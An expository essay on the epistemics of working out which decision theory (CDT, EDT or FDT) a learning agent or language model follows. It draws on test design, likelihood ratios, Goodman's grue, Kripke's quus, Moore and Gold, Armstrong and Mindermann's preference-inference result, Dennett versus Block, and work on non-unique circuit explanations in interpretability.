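When each test has two options, k tests allow 2^k patterns of choices, so telling five distinguishable candidates apart takes at least three tests. It never takes more than four. The six theories in MacDermott and colleagues' scheme form five distinguishable groups, and three problems separate them: transparent Newcomb, the twin dilemma and XOR blackmail.

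A tester using this procedure can settle on a theory even when the right one isn't on the list. A tester who considers only CDT and EDT and runs Newcomb's problem will classify every one-boxer as an EDT agent, including those that follow FDT. Running more tests than the minimum helps catch this error, because a learner that follows none of the listed theories may then make a series of choices that fits none of them.

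### How much each choice is worth

Actual learners explore, misread problems and make mistakes, so their choices don't always match the theory they follow. Suppose a learner departs from its theory's recommendation in 10% of its choices, at random. On a test where CDT and EDT disagree, the choice that CDT recommends has a probability of 0.9 if the learner follows CDT and 0.1 if it follows EDT, which gives a likelihood ratio of 9. Ratios from independent choices multiply, so three choices that all fit CDT give 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 to 1. A tester who started with even odds between the two theories should then be about 99.9% sure that the learner follows CDT.

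The result is often less clear. A CDT learner with a 10% error rate makes three CDT choices in a row only 73% of the time. If one of the three choices goes the other way, the odds in favor of CDT are 9 to 1. With a 30% error rate, even three CDT choices give odds of only about 13 to 1.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, prove a lower limit on the number of trials that a claim about a system requires. They define a quantity D*, which is the information per trial that separates the system from the nearest one for which the claim is false, when the experimenter allocates the trials as well as possible. The information is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Suppose the tester accepts a probability of at most α of asserting a false claim, and uses a method that is sure to assert the claim eventually if it is true. The average number of trials is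 then at least

log(1/α) / D*

For the learner with a 10% error rate, the only rival is an EDT learner with the same error rate, and D* is 0.8 × ln 9, or about 1.76. The limit is 1.7 trials when α is 0.05 and 3.9 when α is 0.001.

A tester seldom knows the error rate, though. A more cautious claim is that the learner makes the CDT choice more than half the time in a certain problem. The nearest way for this to be false is a rate of exactly one half. With α at 0.05, the same formula gives these limits:

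| True rate of CDT choices | D* | Average number of trials, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.368 | 8 |
| 0.6 | 0.0201 | 149 |
| 0.55 | 0.0050 | 598 |

Halving the distance from one half roughly quadruples the number of trials needed. If D* is zero, no number of trials is enough, because a tester using a method with error level α will assert the claim with probability at most α, however many trials they run. D* is zero in environments where the theories recommend the same actions.

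### Why repeats are worth less than new problems

The figure of 729 to 1 holds only if the learner's errors are independent, and they usually aren't across three runs of the same problem. A learner that misreads the problem once will probably misread it again, and a language model that has memorized an answer will keep giving it.

For example, suppose there is an 8% chance that the learner misunderstands Newcomb's problem in a way that reverses its answer in every run. The learner also slips in about 2.4% of runs, independently each time. Its overall error rate is still 10%, so one choice gives odds of 9 to 1. But three matching choices raise the odds only to about 11.5 to 1, and a thousand won't raise them further. Matching choices practically rule out a slip, but a misunderstanding would produce them too, so the odds stay at 0.92 to 0.08.

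New problems help most when no single misunderstanding could explain the learner's choices in all of them. A CDT agent that thinks it may be a simulation, for example, can take one box in both versions of Newcomb's problem because of that one belief. The tester should therefore choose problems in which the most likely sources of error differ, such as one with a predictor that runs the learner, one with a predictor that doesn't, and one with a twin.

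### Each rewarded trial is also training

Independence also fails if the learner keeps learning during the test. For example, suppose a Q-learner faces a Newcomb problem with prizes of 5 and 10 and a predictor that always foresees the actual choice. The learner has a learning rate of 0.5, explores 10% of the time, and starts with estimates of 4 for one-boxing and 6 for two-boxing.

At first the learner mostly takes both boxes and gets 5 each time it does, so its estimate for two-boxing drops toward 5 but stays above 4. Then it happens to explore one-boxing and gets 10, which raises its estimate for one-boxing to 7. From then on it mostly takes one box. If this happens in the eighth of 20 trials, the tester may record 7 two-boxing choices followed by 13 of one-boxing. The average of 65% one-boxing doesn't describe any policy the learner had, since it took one box with probability 0.1 before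 the switch and 0.9 after it.

To measure one policy many times, the tester has to switch off the learner's updates and clear its memory between trials. With a language model, this means keeping the weights fixed and starting a new conversation for each trial, because even with fixed weights a model can adapt to payoffs shown earlier in the same conversation.

A learning algorithm can settle on a different policy each time it is trained, so a hundred tests of one frozen policy still sample only one of the algorithm's possible results. To learn about the algorithm, a tester should train it from scratch many times with different random seeds, then freeze and test each resulting policy. Twenty training runs with five tests each are more informative about the algorithm than one run with a hundred tests.

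If the copies receive rewards, a tester should use separate copies for each problem, because an early test may influence later ones. When researchers trained Kimi on prisoner's dilemmas against itself, its answers about predictors also changed, although it had not been trained on those.

### Rules built to fit the tests

So far the tester had a closed list. If any rule at all is a candidate, no finite set of tests can identify the learner's theory. Let T be the set of situations in which the tester has observed the learner, and suppose that it always did what CDT recommends. Now define a rule R:

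- in a situation that belongs to T, do what CDT recommends
- in any other situation, do what EDT recommends

Suppose a rule R agrees with causal decision theory (CDT) on every problem tested but disagrees with it on some untested ones. R and CDT fit the results equally well, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1 and the tests don't change their relative odds. The tester can run another test on which R and CDT disagree, and if the learner again does what CDT recommends, that refutes R. But a different rule can still agree with CDT on every problem tested so far and disagree on an untested one. If there are ten problems with two options each and the tester has run four of them, 64 rules fit the results, one for each combination of choices on the other six.

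The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed this problem for science in general in the 1950s. He called a thing "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" imply different colors for emeralds first examined after that date. Goodman argued that whether a word looks artificial depends on which words one starts with. He was answering the objection that "grue" is artificial because it mentions a date, and the same answer applies to the objection that R is artificial because it mentions the tests. Let S be the reverse of R, so that S follows EDT in tested situations and CDT elsewhere. To someone who takes R and S as basic, CDT looks artificial, because its definition becomes "do what R recommends in tested situations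 and what S recommends elsewhere".

Saul Kripke's 1982 puzzle about rules goes further. He imagined a function, "quus", that gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. If a person has only ever added numbers below 57, all their past answers fit both functions. Goodman asked which pattern to expect in future, whereas Kripke asked what makes it true that the person meant addition all along. One can reply that they would have answered 125 if asked for 68 + 57, but people make mistakes, and calling an answer a mistake already assumes which function they meant.

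Testers face this difficulty whenever they speak of an error rate. If a learner takes both boxes in 90% of trials, it may be following CDT and making mistakes in the other 10%, or it may be correctly following a rule that prescribes one-boxing with probability 0.1. On Kripke's view, the program's code doesn't settle which, because physical machines break down, and whether an output is a breakdown depends on what the designer meant the machine to do. A learner's designer wrote the learning algorithm but didn't intend any particular policy, so it is hard to use the designer's intentions to decide which of the policy's outputs are errors.

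Rules like R also arise without anyone designing them. A language model follows such a rule if it recites published answers to the famous problems and reasons differently about everything else. Its training data then plays the role of T. Testing the model on new problems can help detect this kind of rule, but can't exclude every rule like R, because any finite set of problems leaves out others on which a rule could differ.

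### A limit on the learner's size

The tester can learn more by assuming something about the learner. In 1956, the computer scientist Edward Moore studied experiments on machines with a finite number of internal states. The experimenter can feed in symbols and read the output but can't open the machine. Moore proved that for every such experiment on a machine, some other machine would have given the same results but behaves differently in a further experiment. But if the experimenter knows an upper limit on the number of states, a finite experiment can be enough.

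This follows from the same counting argument as for N theories. Suppose two machines have at most n states each, and group their states, at most 2n in total, by whether they give the same outputs for every sequence of k inputs. If increasing k by one doesn't split any group, longer sequences won't either. The states start in one group and can't form more than 2n, so if the two machines ever behave differently from given starting states, they do so within 2n − 1 inputs.

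Limiting the learner's size excludes rules that require too much memory. Suppose a deterministic learner has at most 50 states, and the tester gives it the same problem 50 times in a row without resetting it. By the end, it must have repeated a state. If it took both boxes every time, it is now in a loop and will keep taking both boxes for as long as the problem is repeated. So it can't be following CDT for the first 100 rounds and EDT after that.

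Moore showed that a size limit makes identification possible, but no tester could run the full experiment on a Q-learner or a language model. Comparing two ten-state machines on every sequence of 19 problems drawn from four types would take about 275 billion sequences. A Q-learner that stores just two 32-bit values can be in 2 to the power 64 states, and a language model has billions of weights.

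### Convergence without a signal

E. Mark Gold proposed a weaker goal in 1967, in a study of how someone could learn a language from examples. His learner guesses a grammar after every example. It identifies the language "in the limit" if it makes only finitely many wrong guesses and then stays with a correct one. It doesn't have to be able to detect when its guesses have stopped changing for good.

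A tester could do this with decision rules. The tester would fix an infinite list of programs, each of which gives a choice for every situation, and always guess the first program that fits all the results so far. Suppose some program on the list matches the learner's policy, and the tester eventually tests each situation. Every program before the first match makes a wrong prediction in some situation, so a test will eventually rule it out. There are only finitely many such programs, so the guess eventually stops changing.

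The tester can't tell when this point has come, because the next test could always refute the current guess. The list is also a restriction, because Gold showed that no computable method can identify every function that some program computes for all inputs. The tester has to settle for a smaller class, such as programs with a running-time limit fixed in advance.

A tester can also make foolish guesses along the way, such as guessing R after ten CDT choices, and still converge to the truth in the limit. The philosopher Oliver Schulte therefore adds further aims, including converging quickly and changing guesses as seldom as possible. *Means-Ends Epistemology* (Schulte 2001) uses aims of this kind to defend the natural generalization in a version of Goodman's riddle.

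The defense could also apply to decision rules. Suppose the learner either always follows CDT or follows CDT up to some test and EDT from then on. A tester who guesses "always CDT" until an EDT choice appears changes the guess at most once. Another tester sees ten CDT choices and guesses that the switch comes after the tenth. If the eleventh choice also fits CDT, this tester has to give up that guess, and may have to change again if the switch comes at test 30. Renaming the rules, as Goodman did, doesn't affect how often each tester changes their mind. The argument gives a reason to guess "always CDT" first, but it doesn't make that theory more likely to be true, and it depends on which possibilities one allows.

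### Separating goals from the way of choosing

A result about inferring human preferences suggests that simplicity isn't enough to decide between hypotheses when the tester has to work out both an agent's goals and its way of choosing. So the tester may not be able to dismiss R just because it is more complicated than CDT, though scientists often rely on that kind of judgment.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function, which states what the person wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. Even an observer who knows the complete policy cannot work out the two parts without further assumptions, because for any reward function, there is a planner that turns it into that policy.

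The usual remedy is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of the thing in question. They then list three absurd explanations that fit any policy:

| Planner | What the person wants |
|---|---|
| Carries out the policy whatever the person wants | Nothing; every outcome is worth 0 |
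| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | To do what the policy prescribes, which is worth 1 |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Not to do what the policy prescribes, which is worth −1 |

Each of these can be built from a description of the policy and a few extra instructions. Every explanation of the policy contains a description of it, because applying the planner to the reward function yields the policy. So no explanation can be much simpler than these three. This holds for any programming language that can express the extra instructions briefly.

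They also show that each explanation has a mirror image of about the same complexity, made by reversing both the goal and the way the person plans. For example, someone who wants money and pursues it in a certain biased way would act exactly like someone who wants to be poor but plans so badly that they pursue money instead. No observation of the policy can distinguish the two explanations, although an assistant that tried to help would act in opposite ways depending on which one it accepted.

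Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion that a preference for simplicity misleads the observer also depends on a conjecture that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones. They argue that human biases involve many details, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They add that people in different cultures disagree about what is rational, that one person's answers change with the order of the questions, and that nobody has found a simple method for inferring goals from behavior after thousands of years.

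These arguments show that the reasonable explanation is complex. But the policy is complex too, and if people really do act by pursuing goals in a biased way, describing those goals and biases might be the shortest way to generate it. The absurd explanations would then be slightly longer, because they have to include a description of the policy. One could make a similar argument about physics, since a law that lists all events "explains" every one of them, but most people don't conclude that simplicity is useless for finding the laws of nature. The mirror image is harder to rule out by simplicity, because it differs from the reasonable explanation by two minus signs, and which of the two is shorter may depend on the programming language.

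### The argument applied to decision theories

Armstrong and Mindermann don't discuss CDT or EDT, but one can adapt their argument by treating the planner as a decision theory plus some beliefs. Any policy for one-off decisions has a corresponding goal, worth 1 if the agent follows the policy and 0 if it doesn't. The action alone determines whether the agent achieves this goal, so EDT, CDT and FDT all recommend the policy, whatever the agent believes about predictors and twins. Even a complete record of two-boxing and defection therefore fits an EDT agent with a suitable goal.

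Preferring simpler explanations helps somewhat, but perhaps less than one would hope. Suppose a learner does what CDT recommends for someone who wants money. A rival explanation on which the learner follows EDT must give it the goal of doing what a CDT agent that wants money would do. Describing this rival takes the description of the CDT agent plus the EDT formula and a few instructions, so the CDT explanation is simpler by a fixed amount. Under a standard simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so 20 extra bits would make the rival about a million times less likely. But the number of extra bits depends on the programming language used for the descriptions, and more tests of behavior don't increase it.

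The problem is probably less serious for simple programs than for people. Researchers know the rewards they gave a Q-learner, and the decision theories have short formulas, so the intended explanation may well be the shortest. The problem could be more serious for a language model, because nobody knows precisely what its goals are after training.

Armstrong and Mindermann themselves say that their result is "no reason for despair". They hope that a few minimal assumptions about the planner and the reward will be enough to infer the rest from data. For decision theories, the assumptions can be quite modest. Suppose the opaque box may hold $1,000,000, the transparent box holds $500,000, and the tester assumes that:

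1. The learner follows either CDT or EDT and values every dollar alike.
2. It values one-boxing or two-boxing for its own sake at no more than $10,000.
3. It gives less than a 49% chance to its choice affecting what is in the opaque box.
4. At the moment of choosing, it thinks the predictor is at least 76% accurate about either choice.

A CDT learner then takes both boxes, because one-boxing costs it $500,000 and can gain it at most $490,000 through the opaque box and $10,000 for its own sake. An EDT learner takes one box. At 76% accuracy, it expects $520,000 more from the opaque box if it one-boxes, which is $20,000 more than it gives up by leaving the transparent box. A dislike of one-boxing can offset at most $10,000 of that advantage. So one noiseless choice identifies the theory, even though the tester knows the learner's beliefs and goals only roughly.

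The tester has to support these assumptions with evidence other than the choice itself, such as results from rounds in which a coin toss determines whether the box is filled. Interpreting that evidence also requires assumptions. The representation theorems don't remove the need for assumptions, because they rest on assumptions about states, bets or suppositions.

### When every choice is known

Now suppose the tester knows what the learner would choose in every possible situation. Rules like R are no longer a problem, because no untested situations remain. But many computations can produce the same choices. For Newcomb's problem with the usual prizes, one program could calculate the two EDT sums and compare them, another could check whether p is above 0.5005, and a third could look up p in a table. CDT with suitable self-locating beliefs can also give the same choices as EDT.

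Two small networks built by He and colleagues are an exact example of this gap. In one, which is recurrent, the units feed back into each other. In the other, a chain, the signal passes through once. When an experimenter sets the input and reads the output two steps later, each output has the same probability in both networks. Yet their integrated information, a measure of how far a network's parts work as a whole, is 0.28 bits for the recurrent network and zero for the chain. No number of such experiments can distinguish the networks, because D* is zero. But if the experimenter also records a single unit inside the network, about 17 trials give odds of 20 to 1, and recording all four units reduces this to about four trials.

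"Every possible situation" covers more for a learning algorithm than for a frozen policy, whose complete behavior leaves out what the learner would do after more training. The algorithm's situations include every possible history of rewards, so a lookup table that matched its complete behavior would need an entry for each history. Even that table would omit what happens when somebody edits the program.

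### Is there anything more to following a theory?

Taking what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the "intentional stance" toward a system means treating it as an agent with beliefs and desires and predicting that it will do what is rational given them. Dennett argued that if this strategy predicts the system's behavior reliably and in detail, the system really has those beliefs and desires, and no further fact about its inner computation could make that description false. On this view, a learner follows CDT if treating it as a CDT agent is the best way to predict its choices. If CDT with odd beliefs and EDT with ordinary ones predict those choices equally well, there may be no fact about which one it follows.

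Dennett also wanted a description to be more compact than a list of the facts. Suppose a tester records 1,000 two-option choices, 95% of which match what CDT recommends. Listing them all takes 1,000 bits, while identifying the 50 exceptions takes about 280. CDT is therefore a real pattern in the behavior if the tester can write down CDT and the learner's beliefs and goals in less than about 700 bits. R would save far fewer bits if it had to list each tested situation separately.

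The best-known objection comes from the philosopher Ned Block, who imagined a machine that stores every sensible reply to every possible conversation of a certain length. The machine would converse as well as a person, but Block denied that it is intelligent because it only looks up its replies. By the same intuition, a program that looks up EDT's recommendations in a table fits EDT without following it.

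Dennett's defenders can reply that such a table would be impossibly large, and that whoever filled it in had to do the reasoning. This is a good reply for unlimited conversation, but a table for a few hundred decision problems is easy to store, and trained networks do memorize answers. But someone who shares Block's intuition still has to explain which internal differences count, since two programs that calculate the EDT sums in a different order surely follow the same theory.

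The two sides disagree less than they seem to when a tester has only finitely many results. Someone who cares only about behavior still wants to predict what the learner will do in untested situations, and evidence about its internal workings can help with that. The two sides disagree about a case in which all behavior is known but the mechanism is not. The intentional stance is enough to support the claim that a theory fits the learner's behavior throughout a class of environments, but the claim that the learner calculates what the theory prescribes needs more support, unless one adopts Dennett's view of what such claims mean.

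### What one can learn from the inside

With a Q-learner, the tester can read the code. In a trained neural network, the code specifies only how to multiply and add the weights, and the calculation the tester wants to find is encoded in the weights. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover it by looking for a circuit, a part of the network that performs the calculation on its own, and for an algorithm that describes what the circuit computes.

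Changing a network's internal activity can distinguish programs whose ordinary behavior is identical. In Newcomb's problem, an EDT calculation needs two probabilities of a full box, one for each action, while a CDT calculation uses the same probability for both. Suppose a tester found a group of neurons that seemed to carry the probability of a full box given one-boxing, and replaced its activity with what it would be for a less accurate predictor. An EDT calculation should then lower the value of one-boxing and leave the value of two-boxing unchanged, while a CDT calculation has no such separate probability to change. A network that looks up memorized answers may not respond in any orderly way.

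A network may have more than one explanation that passes the tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined networks small enough to try a huge number of candidate explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, meaning it output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs was 1. They found 85 circuits in it that did this perfectly. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates.

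They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and looking for groups of neurons that matched the intermediate steps. Neurons counted as a match only if replacing their activity with their activity on another input changed the output exactly as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. So even an intervention test like the one just described for EDT and CDT could confirm both theories.

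As the width of the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks, which suggests that a tester should prefer networks that have learned many decision problems to those trained on one. Choosing the interpretation with the fewest parts didn't narrow the options to one, and Méloux and colleagues ask why one extra node should be a reason to reject a different interpretation.

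These are toy networks, but there is some evidence from language models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) takes groups of neurons that would be reported in a demonstration as responsible for an answer, in pre-trained models from three families, and tests every subset of each group. Alternative circuits turn up often when a model is unsure of its answer, and less often when it is confident. If this carries over to decision problems, explanations will be least reliable on questions where a model wavers between two theories.

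Some differences between explanations don't matter when the question is which decision theory an algorithm follows. Méloux et al. count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. A tester doesn't need to know where the EDT calculation takes place, as long as every explanation that passes the tests has separate probabilities for the two actions. One can therefore test a specific claim without finding a unique explanation. He et al. test, for example, whether some set of at most two components carries the answer to a task, which can be true of several sets at once. In seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, they certified 220 of 223 claims about circuits. They correctly predicted the range of the number of interventions in 89% of cases. Nobody has yet reported such a test for a claim about a model's decision theory.

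Even a certified claim may apply to only one trained network. He and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks to track whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones, and all reached 100% accuracy. The smallest set of units that carried the answer had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Trained networks can also differ in the algorithm they use. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reviews work on networks that learn addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 is 2. Small changes to the training settings or the initial weights can lead to different algorithms, which researchers call "Clock" and "Pizza". So one learning algorithm could produce two networks that make the same choices in every decision problem, one by an EDT calculation and the other in some other way.

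The same review mentions networks that run several imperfect copies of an algorithm in parallel. A network might likewise contain a rough EDT calculation and a rough CDT calculation, and choose according to whichever has more influence in a given problem. The question of which theory it follows would then have no single answer, even for someone who understood the network completely.

Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic reply that explanations need only be useful for prediction and control. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions, and physicists use whichever is convenient. A tester who takes this view can accept two explanations of a learner if both correctly predict the effects of retraining it and of changing its internal activity. This is close to Dennett's position, except that the predictions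 cover the network's internal workings as well as its choices.

It may also help to treat a match as a matter of degree. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that the standard definition of a match between a network and an algorithm leaves no room for partial or imperfect explanations, and suggests measuring distances between the numbers that networks compute. With a measure like this, a tester could report how closely the network from each training run approximates the EDT calculation and the CDT calculation.
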